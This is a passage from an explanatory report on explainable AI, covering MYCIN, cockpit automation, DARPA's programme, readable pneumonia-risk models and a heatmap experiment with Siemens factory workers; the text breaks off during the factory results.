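# Explainable AI as a basis for human–machine collaboration and trustworthy AI

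## Why people want machine-learning systems to explain themselves

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems, in a form they can check and use. Most of its work concerns machine learning, the method behind systems that recognise images, predict illness or write text, because machine learning produces programs that even their makers cannot easily read. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a correct and usable account of why a system produced its output. People who want more of it expect that someone who knows the reason for an answer will be better able to accept good answers and reject bad ones, and so to work with the machine instead of obeying or ignoring it.

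### Written programs and trained models

A programmer could build a phone app that identifies wild mushrooms the way a field guide does. The forager ticks boxes to describe the cap, underside and flesh, and the app applies rules. For example, if the cap is egg-yellow, the flesh is pale, and blunt ridges run down the stem where other mushrooms have thin gills, the app displays "chanterelle". A person wrote every rule and had a reason for it. When the app displays a wrong name, the programmer can find the rule responsible and fix it.

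The makers could also train a model. They would collect many photographs labeled with the correct species and set up a formula that turns a photograph's pixels into a score for each species. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, which start out random, so its first results are useless. For each photograph, a training procedure compares the formula's result with the correct label and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the formula identifies most mushrooms correctly, including those in photographs outside the collection.

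In this version, the makers chose the photographs, the general shape of the formula and the measure of error, and the procedure set the numbers, so nobody wrote a rule about ridges. The makers can print every number and still not know why a particular photograph was classified as a chanterelle, since usually no single number represents a stem or a cap. A good test score does not show why either. Suppose that most chanterelles in the collection were in baskets, because people photograph them after picking, while the jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous orange lookalike, was on rotting wood. A formula that responded to baskets would do well on those photographs and on test photographs from the same source, but it would classify a jack-o'-lantern in a forager's basket as a chanterelle.

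A black box is a model whose path from input to output a person cannot follow by inspecting it. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the techniques behind machine learning's recent successes as high-performing and opaque. *The Next Frontier* (Holzinger, 2021) adds that the strongest models are also fragile, and that changing a few pixels can switch the output for a photographed skin cancer from malignant to benign. A user who sees only the output cannot notice this error.

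### A program that could cite its own rules

People wanted computer programs to give reasons before trained models became dominant. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised doctors on which bacteria were behind an infection and which drugs to give. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge written as if–then rules. Edward Shortliffe, one of its builders, first added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code, to help programmers find errors. As MYCIN's developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a medical program at MIT, then made explanation a goal in its own right. Gorry argued that a program for experts had to give reasons a physician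 could understand, so that the physician could correct a faulty step.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues first published in 1977, includes a sample consultation with MYCIN. The program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is working through. It already has the organism's reaction to a laboratory stain, its rod shape and its tolerance of oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection came from outside the hospital, those three facts are strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves up a level and shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. The command HOW moves down a level to show where a fact came from. For the oxygen tolerance, it displays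 another rule. For the stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

The program showed the rule it had run, so its explanation could hardly be false. The tick-box mushroom app could do the same, but the trained app has no such rule to show.

A program's explanation could be accurate but still leave out the reasons for its rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes what happened when the MYCIN project tried to teach medical students from the program's rules. One rule withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from children under eight. MYCIN could display this rule but not explain it, because nobody had recorded that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when a grave infection justifies breaking the rule. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical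 reason. It tried competing rules in the order its builders had entered them, and that order helped determine which question it asked next. When the project asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not say why the rules were correct.

Looking back, MYCIN's developers gave five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. In their later survey, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable advisory system. Understanding and debugging help people find out whether the program is right, but an explanation can persuade a doctor just as well when the program is wrong. The developers defended persuasion on the grounds that doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, so they must understand it and sometimes need persuading.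 This defence holds only if the reasons that persuade doctors are also good reasons.

### Machines that surprised their operators

Research on cockpit automation led to a similar demand. In the 1980s and 1990s airlines brought in flight computers that could run much of a flight, and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, studied how crews coped. A team from the US aviation regulator reported in 1996 that it "frequently heard about automation 'surprises'", in which the automation behaved in ways the crew did not expect (quoted in *Understanding Autoflight*). *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. It illustrates the danger with ice on a wing. The automation compensates for the uneven lift without any sign to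 the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then have to take over late and unprepared, when the aircraft is already in trouble.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* attributes the incidents to breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, rather than to the pilots or the amount of automation. It reports the same patterns among doctors who used computer-based equipment in critical care. The flight computers also ran written programs, unlike the trained mushroom app, which is opaque to both its makers and its users. Their engineers could in principle account for every mode, but the pilots could not when they needed to. A system can therefore be opaque to its user even when its maker understands it fully, and a readable program does not solve that problem by itself.

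As a remedy, these researchers proposed designing automation as a member of a team. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and must be able to redirect it. Klein's group added predictability, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned observability, predictability and directability into requirements for engineers building robots that work alongside people. The mushroom app would be observable if it displayed how certain its answer was and which parts of the photograph had influenced it. It would be predictable if a forager knew in advance that it does badly on old or rain-soaked specimens. It would be directable if the forager could enter "orange flesh inside" and get a revised answer.

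Johnson and colleagues tie the three requirements to interdependence, by which they mean the relationships that two parties rely on to manage what each needs from the other in a joint task. These relationships can create new needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog, for example, then needs a way to control where it leads. Similarly, a forager who starts using an app needs to know when to overrule it.

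Explanations serve at most two of the three requirements. They can make a machine's workings visible and its behaviour easier to predict, but a forager who learns that the app has responded to the basket, and has no way to correct it, can only stop using it. Predictability does not strictly require explanations. Klein and colleagues observe that members of skilled human teams become predictable to one another through shared knowledge and long experience of working together. They also note that coordination requires signalling and monitoring, which take time and energy that could have gone to the task. Reading an explanation also takes time and energy away from the task.

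### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched an explainable AI programme in May 2017 and planned to run it for four years. It used the term for systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. According to the programme's page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA wanted to make models more explainable while keeping them highly accurate, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who must decide which of a system's many alerts to pursue, and operators who send out autonomous vehicles.

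Gunning and Aha, who set out the programme's design, list the questions that such a user should be able to answer: "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?", when the system succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Eleven teams worked on models and on the screens or dialogues that present explanations. A twelfth, from the Florida institute where several of Klein's co-authors worked, studied the psychology of explanation.

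The teams could choose from three strategies. The first was to alter deep neural networks, the many-layered formulas behind most image recognition, so that they learned more explainable features or generated explanations along with their answers. The second was to use other learning techniques that yield more structured models. The third was to leave a black-box model unchanged, vary its inputs, observe its outputs and infer a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way. The choice rested on the assumption that accuracy and explainability trade off against each other. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a chart that has deep networks at the accurate end and decision trees, which are series of simple questions, at the explainable end. They call the chart "notional", meaning that it plots an impression of the field rather than measurements.

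Unlike much technical work, the programme required explanations to be tested on people. Gunning and Aha describe a chain in which an explanation contributes to the user's mental model, meaning the user's working idea of how the system behaves, and the mental model can improve the user's performance at the task. The whole process contributes to appropriate or inappropriate trust. The evaluators needed to measure each link separately. They planned to compare people who used a system with its explanations, with partial explanations or with none, and people who used an ordinary system that offered no explanations.

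In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 slide deck from late in the programme, DARPA's Turek drew lessons from user studies with about 12,700 participants. The task has to be hard enough for an explanation to be useful, and the mental effort of interpreting the explanation can interfere with the task. Turek also reports that people's trust rose more when they could give the system advice than when they only received explanations, which is consistent with researchers' calls for directability.

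### Explanations, trust and reliance

DARPA's three strategies cut across the distinction between readable models and after-the-fact explanations, which matters for the rest of this report. A readable model is simple enough that its own parts serve as the explanation. The tick-box app is one, and so is a trained model if its makers restrict it to a short list of rules or a small sum of points. An after-the-fact, or "post-hoc", explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that is not readable itself. For the photograph app, this might be a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it may not match how the model works.

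Many researchers also use "interpretability", often to mean the same thing as explainability. When they distinguish the two, interpretability usually means how far a person can follow a model's own workings. A black box has little interpretability, but a separate method may still give it some explainability. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, divide the work among three groups. Algorithm researchers make the model explainable, data scientists turn the result into text, pictures or speech, and designers, developers and cognitive scientists who know the field of use build the interface that presents it to people. An explanation can go wrong at any of these stages.

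Explanations also differ in scope. The forager with a specimen in hand wants an explanation of one output, such as "The ridges on the stem counted most for this photograph." A mushroom society deciding whether to recommend the app to its members wants an explanation of the whole model, such as "The app depends mainly on the underside of the mushroom and does badly on photographs from above." Collecting many explanations of single outputs doesn't automatically provide this.

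Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are easily confused. Trust is an attitude that, according to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), guides people when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, to understand completely. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions that researchers cite most. One of them instead defines trust as an intention, which the paper derives by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Reliance is a behaviour, so an observer can see whether the forager eats the mushroom. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, regardless of whether anyone trusts it. The app is trustworthy if it does its job correctly and safely under the conditions in which people use it.

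Trust in a system and reliance on it often differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. A mushroom forager who accepts every answer from an identification app that is right 95 times in 100 will do well on average, but will also accept the five wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the forager is merely complying.

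### The proposal in five steps

With these terms the case for explainable AI as a basis for collaboration becomes a chain of five steps.

1. The explanation is faithful. It reports what actually drove the output, as opposed to merely sounding right. If the basket produced the answer "chanterelle", a faithful explanation mentions the basket.
2. The explanation lets a person understand and predict the system. The forager learns what the app responds to, and can guess before taking the photograph that a basket will mislead it.
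3. Understanding produces appropriate reliance. The forager accepts the name "chanterelle" for a real one and refuses it for the jack-o'-lantern.
4. Appropriate reliance produces synergy, which means that the person and the system together do better than the better of the two alone. The forager can cut the mushroom open and smell it. The app can draw on photographs of species that the forager has never met.
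5. What each party can check gives the whole AI ecosystem grounds for trust. The ecosystem is all the parties around a system: its developers, the organisations and staff that use it, the people it affects, and auditors and regulators.

The middle of the chain is close to DARPA's own. Kong and colleagues apply the chain to teams, where they expect explanations to improve understanding, communication, trust and coordination. They warn that unless explanations go in both directions, the machine becomes a black box to its human partner. They also note that different people need different explanations. An ordinary user wants something short and plain, a pilot or other trained operator wants a detailed explanation in the terms of their field, a developer wants detail for finding faults, and a regulator wants evidence that the system meets a standard. Holzinger links explainability to trustworthy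 AI, which also covers safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and robustness. Explainability can help people check some of these other qualities. The developer who learns about the baskets can collect better photographs, and an auditor can ask whether that happened.

Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds. A forager may understand that the app confuses two species and still be unable to tell which of them is in the basket. A person who shares a model's blind spots gains little from consulting it, however sensibly they rely on it. People can also learn when to rely on a model without being given reasons. A forager could record when the app had been right, for which species and in what light, and go by that. Supporters of explanations therefore have to show that understanding adds enough to what a good track record already provides to justify the effort of reading the explanations.

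Supporters of the proposal also hold that domain experts, who are trained in the field where a system is used, such as medicine or process engineering, and not in machine learning, must help to make explanations correct and usable. Holzinger gives the fullest argument for this. He argues that technical methods mark the parts of an input that contributed to an output, but that these marks do not correspond to anything in a person's own picture of the subject. He coined the word "causability" for the missing quality, which is the measurable extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a causal understanding of the result. In medicine, he argues, the professional must be able to understand a system's decision and then confirm or reject it, which requires interfaces where the expert can ask questions, including what would have happened had the facts been different. He adds that experts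 bring experience and conceptual understanding "sometimes, of course not always".

For the mushroom-identification app, the domain expert is a mycologist. She would recognise a heatmap centred on the basket as a warning, and she would know that a forager can check "blunt ridges that fork" against the specimen but not "texture of the lower region". She can also judge whether a feature is a good reason to call something a chanterelle, but finding out whether the model relied on that feature requires tests on the model. If developers let her approve explanations by how sensible they sound, the app may always mention the ridges while its answers still depend on the basket.

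## Doctors who could read a pneumonia-risk model

Experts can judge a model's reasons only if they can see them. In the 1990s, the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, based at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. The project's doctors and computer scientists had to choose between models whose reasoning they could follow and a more accurate one whose reasoning was hidden.

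### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes data on 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. Clinical experts picked 46 facts about each patient that might help predict survival, such as age, breathing rate and a history of asthma. The researchers built eight kinds of model using 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

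*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, describes one of the eight methods, a program that learned if–then rules. A model that labels every patient low-risk is right about 90% of the time but useless, so the team penalized the program more for labelling a patient low-risk who then died than for labelling a survivor high-risk. The doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the "low-risk" patients to die. When the penalty for missing a death was 30 times as large, the rules labelled 35% of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died.

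On one of the project's datasets, the program also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the data did show this pattern. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

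Test data from the same source could not have exposed the problem, as with the baskets in the mushroom photographs. Ambrosino and colleagues had noted the underlying weakness in their database. It held only hospital patients, so any model trained on it depends on the assumption that people who did well in hospital would do as well at home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02.

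The team nevertheless judged the network too risky to use on patients. If the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the network had surely learned it too. They knew several ways to correct that, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they did not know what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

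The loss of accuracy may have been slight. Cooper and colleagues had each model pick out the patients most likely to survive, and death rates among these patients differed by less than one percentage point between any two models. Still, more than three million Americans got pneumonia each year, so even a small difference could affect many people. A later paper from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), argued for seeking models with the highest possible predictive performance.

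### A model made of curves

Caruana had helped to train the pneumonia models as a graduate student. Two decades later, his group returned to the same 14,199 patients with a type of readable model that they hoped would match the accuracy of a black box. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so a model that uses age in years has to add the same amount of risk between 30 and 40 as between 70 and 80. A generalized additive model replaces the weight with a curve of any shape. The 2015 version also has terms for pairs of inputs:

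$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, so its expected value *E*[*y*] is the probability of death, *p*. The function *g* converts this probability into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which effects can be added. Every patient starts with the score β₀. Each *x*ⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and the curve *f*ⱼ gives the points to add or subtract for it. Each *f*ᵢⱼ gives the points for two facts in combination. Cancer, for example, raises the risk most in the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer could not represent. The Σ signs mean that the points are added up.

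The training procedure builds the curves from many small decision trees. It fits the single-input curves first, then looks for pairs of inputs that account for some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, giving the model 56 terms in all. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so an editor can delete one without biasing the predictions overall.

The scores below are for an invented 45-year-old patient with asthma. The age score is the 2015 model's score for people under 50. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports 20% lower odds of death for patients with asthma in the same data, and the asthma score matches that figure. The baseline corresponds to a death rate of about 10%, and the other scores are made up.

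| Term | Model as trained | Asthma term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Normal blood urea | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Normal breathing rate | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Asthma | −0.22 | 0 |
| Age and breathing rate together | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| All other terms | 0 | 0 |
| **Total score** | **−3.06** | **−2.84** |
| **Probability of death** | **4.5%** | **5.5%** |

The last row comes from the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the total score. For the model as trained, *s* is −3.06, so *p* is about 1/(1 + 21.3), or 4.5%. If a hospital sent home everyone with a risk below 5%, the correction would change this patient's treatment. Doctors who believe that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could go further and set the asthma score to +0.22, which gives a risk of 6.8%. The data cannot show which asthma score is right, because they include no asthma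 patients whom doctors treated at home.

The full model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues did not include the old neural network in this comparison, but its lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the additive model. On these data, then, using a readable model meant little or no loss of accuracy.

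The group also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It performed as well as the best black-box model, but it had more than 4,000 terms, too many curves for anyone to read. The group therefore suggested showing doctors the terms that mattered most for each patient. This explains individual predictions well, but a dangerous curve could go unnoticed until it affects a patient.

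### Recognising an effect of treatment

The asthma pattern reappeared in the 2015 pneumonia model. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds of death at 18% for chronic lung disease and more than 30% for chest pain. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. The team had missed it because they were relying on a separate program's rules to reveal such problems, and that program happened to produce no rule about chest pain.

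Other oddities came from record-keeping. The heart-rate curve showed high risk at very low and very high heart rates, but the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. The database recorded a zero both when a measurement was normal and when nobody had noted one down, and 91% of patients had a zero for heart rate. A doctor who used the curve to judge risk at ordinary heart rates would have been relying on a part of the graph with no patient data.

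The additive model showed these patterns but not what caused them. The asthma curve would look the same whether asthma protected people from pneumonia or got them into intensive care sooner. Readers had to know how hospitals handle asthma to recognise the second possibility, and they had to know the database to explain the missing heart rates.

The treatment explanation is well informed but may be incomplete. Asthma is also associated with better survival in other illnesses. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports a 35% lower hazard of death within 28 days for people with severe sepsis who had stable asthma, though patients having an acute asthma attack were more likely to die in intensive care. A pooled analysis of Spanish COVID-19 patients, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, found 22% lower odds of death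 among those with asthma. Earlier or better care could explain these results too, but so could some other difference between people with and without asthma.

Lengerich and colleagues found more direct evidence that treatment can change the shape of a risk curve. They studied creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, in recent intensive-care records. The risk of death was highest in patients with moderately raised creatinine and lower in those with severely raised levels. The records also listed treatments, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply as creatinine passed 3 and then 6 milligrams per decilitre. Doctors seem to have treated the sickest patients so effectively that these patients did better than those who were less ill. Lengerich and colleagues note that proving this would take prospective research, which follows patients forward from a treatment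 decision.

Whether a curve like this is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, observes that the unedited pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die given the usual care. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know who would die without that care.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

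Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against relying on a method to explain a black-box model when a decision can seriously harm someone. The 1990s team could have taken that approach with its neural network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says that complex and simple models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. She calls the trade-off in DARPA's notional chart a myth. In her example, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

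She then argues that an after-the-fact explanation cannot be completely faithful to the black box. If it reproduced everything the black box computes, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race, an explanation based on race could give nearly the same predictions, and a judge would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

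This argument is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A narrower explanation can be true even if it is incomplete. For example, the pneumonia researchers could have switched the neural network's asthma input on and off for each patient and reported exactly how the output changed. Feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output, is a more elaborate way to probe a black box. But both methods examine particular inputs or patients, and the team was worried about patterns it had not thought to look for.

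Rudin also points to errors that complexity causes in daily use. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. She suggests a law banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate a readable alternative is. She accepts that readable models take more computation and expert time to build, but thinks a flawed model would cost more.

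### Images, text and causes

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful facts. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a sum of curves for individual pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Text has the same problem because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rudin grants that deep networks brought large gains in computer vision, but says that designers can build some forms of readability into them without losing accuracy. Another option is to convert an image into a few meaningful measurements first. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) applies an additive model to satellite images to find overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that form above powerful storms. The model uses few enough curves for a person to follow how it works overall. This approach works only where experts know what to measure, and much of the appeal of deep networks is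 that nobody has to specify the measurements.

Researchers disagree about whether explainable models are less accurate, even on tabular data. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a 2026 study from Ontario, describes explainable boosting machines, the most widely used additive models of this kind, as sacrificing accuracy for explainability. The pneumonia results don't support that as a general rule, but they also don't show that explainable models are always as accurate, so developers need to train both kinds of model on their own data and compare them.

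A readable model can also mislead people because it is so easy to read. Caruana and colleagues warn that people may be tempted to treat the curves as causal. The curves show exactly how the model reaches its predictions, but they rest on correlations, and adding or removing one input would change the curves of others. For example, the risk of dying jumps at about age 67. The group suggested that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain this, but could not rule out chance. An automated system that treated the creatinine curve as causal might try to keep a patient's creatinine high, which could be harmful.

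### Doctors as editors

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people without programming skills fix a bad curve in an additive model by redrawing it on screen. A physician and several researchers used it to remove the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. They also raised the scores of patients over 100, whose predicted risk had dropped to that of people 30 years younger, and smoothed a jump of almost five percentage points between ages 86 and 87.

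The tool shows the consequences of each edit and keeps a log so users can undo edits. The edit for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but among the 28 patients it affected, the model wrongly classed two survivors as likely to die. The tool also showed that women made up a disproportionate share of this group. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed both facts.

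Some edits depended on values as well as medical knowledge. A physician on the team edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether fever medicine works before starting treatment. The physician flattened the dip and generally preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that this preference might be reversed for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

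Experts can also edit a model badly. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists the tool and a model of loan repayment. The model scored applicants with almost no debt as worse risks than those with a little, and the participants disagreed about this pattern. Five thought it made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, another left the pattern in place, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The log would record such an edit but not prevent it.

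*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a review. At a hospital in Münster, two senior physicians and a developer spent four hours on the 85 terms of a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days. They removed 18. Five of these involved a blood-clotting test, and the reviewers needed local knowledge to discover that the old curves no longer applied because the hospital had started to perform the test differently in 2019.

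Other decisions were harder to defend. The reviewers tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they relied on the model more when a curve was difficult to interpret. They removed all five two-input terms because they could not tell what these meant for patients, although the model ranked them as its most important. Removing those terms probably helped, since a version without them had already scored better on recent patients. Removing the 13 single-input curves lowered the AUC only from 0.681 to 0.680. The study therefore shows that doctors can remove curves they distrust with little loss of accuracy, but not that they chose the right ones. Hegselmann and colleagues expected that other reviewers would often have chosen differently.

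### Readable models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these models for problems other than pneumonia. *Accuracy is not enough* (2025) compares an explainable boosting machine with four other methods for assessing sepsis risk in an emergency department. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) uses the models to predict sideways ground movement in earthquakes. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate additive model possible and then letting experts remove or add terms, even if accuracy falls.

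Black boxes with separate explanations are also still in use, and some are called interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, from September 2026, predicts deaths with large collections of decision trees and explains the predictions with SHAP, a feature-attribution method. Rudin would class these models as explained black boxes, not interpretable ones. A hospital that asks a supplier for an "interpretable" model could receive either kind.

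Lengerich and colleagues argue that models still need inspection because better treatment can make the data more misleading. The fall in risk at very high creatinine levels became more pronounced between two successive sets of intensive-care records. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every machine-learning model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use, and that clinicians need to be involved from early in its development.

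In the same interview, he said that many people who use a finished model never want to look at it. They want a red, yellow or green light, and would ask for more only if the model's prediction strongly conflicted with their own judgment. The doctors who read the curves are therefore mostly the few who check a model before a hospital adopts it. Neither the pneumonia studies nor the Münster review measured whether a readable model helped doctors make better decisions at the bedside, and clinicians who see an explanation can still miss a flaw in the model.

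## Factory workers and radiologists shown where the AI looked

The readable pneumonia model used a table of facts about each patient. For photographs and X-rays, developers usually explain the AI's output afterward instead, most often with a heatmap laid over the picture. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested whether heatmaps help people who inspect images for a living. They gave some factory workers an AI system's score for each product and others the same score with a heatmap, then ran a similar experiment with radiologists. Heatmaps improved the average result in both experiments, but only the factory workers became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

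### Making a heatmap

Occlusion is the easiest method to understand. A program covers one patch of an image with a grey square, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. It repeats this for patches across the image, then makes a heatmap by colouring each patch according to the size of the change. Suppose the mushroom app gives a photograph a chanterelle score of 0.90. Covering the stem lowers the score to 0.85, and covering the basket lowers it to 0.30. The heatmap would be bright over the basket and faint over the stem.

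Occlusion can miss parts of the image that the model uses. If either end of the basket is enough for the app to reach its answer, covering one end at a time doesn't change the output, and the heatmap leaves the whole basket dark. The training images also contained no grey squares, so part of any change in the output may come from the square itself.

The radiologists' heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a quicker method for deep networks. It uses the network's formula to calculate how strongly each visual feature raises the output, then marks where those features appear in the image. Red and yellow areas contributed most to the output, and blue areas least.

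The factory system, by contrast, compared each product photograph with photographs of faultless products, as Senoner and colleagues explain. The score measured their overall similarity, and the heatmap marked where they differed. Like the flight computers, this system was opaque mainly to its users.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing or wrong components. The screen also displayed a faultless board of the same type, as in the workers' normal job, and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. Senoner and colleagues chose at random who would also see heatmaps. They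 analysed the decisions of 48 workers, who had almost 14 years' experience on average. Of these, 26 saw heatmaps and 22 did not.

Only 14% of the boards were defective, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on good boards and the success rate on defective ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{good boards approved}}{\text{all good boards}} + \frac{\text{defective boards rejected}}{\text{all defective boards}}\right)$$

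The AI alone approved 169 of the 172 good boards (98.3%) and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones (92.9%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 95.6%, compared with 50% for approving every board.

Workers who saw only the score averaged 88.6%, well below the AI itself, while workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3%. The difference is 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), so the benefit is clear but its size is uncertain. Both groups took about five seconds per board. The researchers excluded six workers for running out of time, five of whom had no heatmap, but including all the excluded workers gives a similar difference of 8.1 points.

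In these results, each worker made about 13 mistakes without heatmaps and three with them. Most of the extra mistakes came from under-reliance on the AI. Workers without heatmaps overruled 6.5% of its correct outputs, compared with 1.4% for workers with heatmaps. A worker who sees a low score with no explanation has to search the whole board, and may conclude that the AI is wrong after finding nothing.

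Heatmaps also helped workers catch the AI's errors. Workers overruled 96.9% of its wrong outputs with heatmaps (126 of 130 decisions), compared with 86.4% without them (95 of 110). But the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, and every worker judged the same five, so the result might have been different with five other boards.

The workers with heatmaps beat the AI alone by 0.7 points on average, and 19 of the 26 workers beat it individually. That suggests synergy, although the experiment had no group of workers without AI for comparison. The published figures imply that workers with heatmaps rejected nearly every defective board the AI had missed, but passed about two of the 26 defective boards it had correctly flagged.

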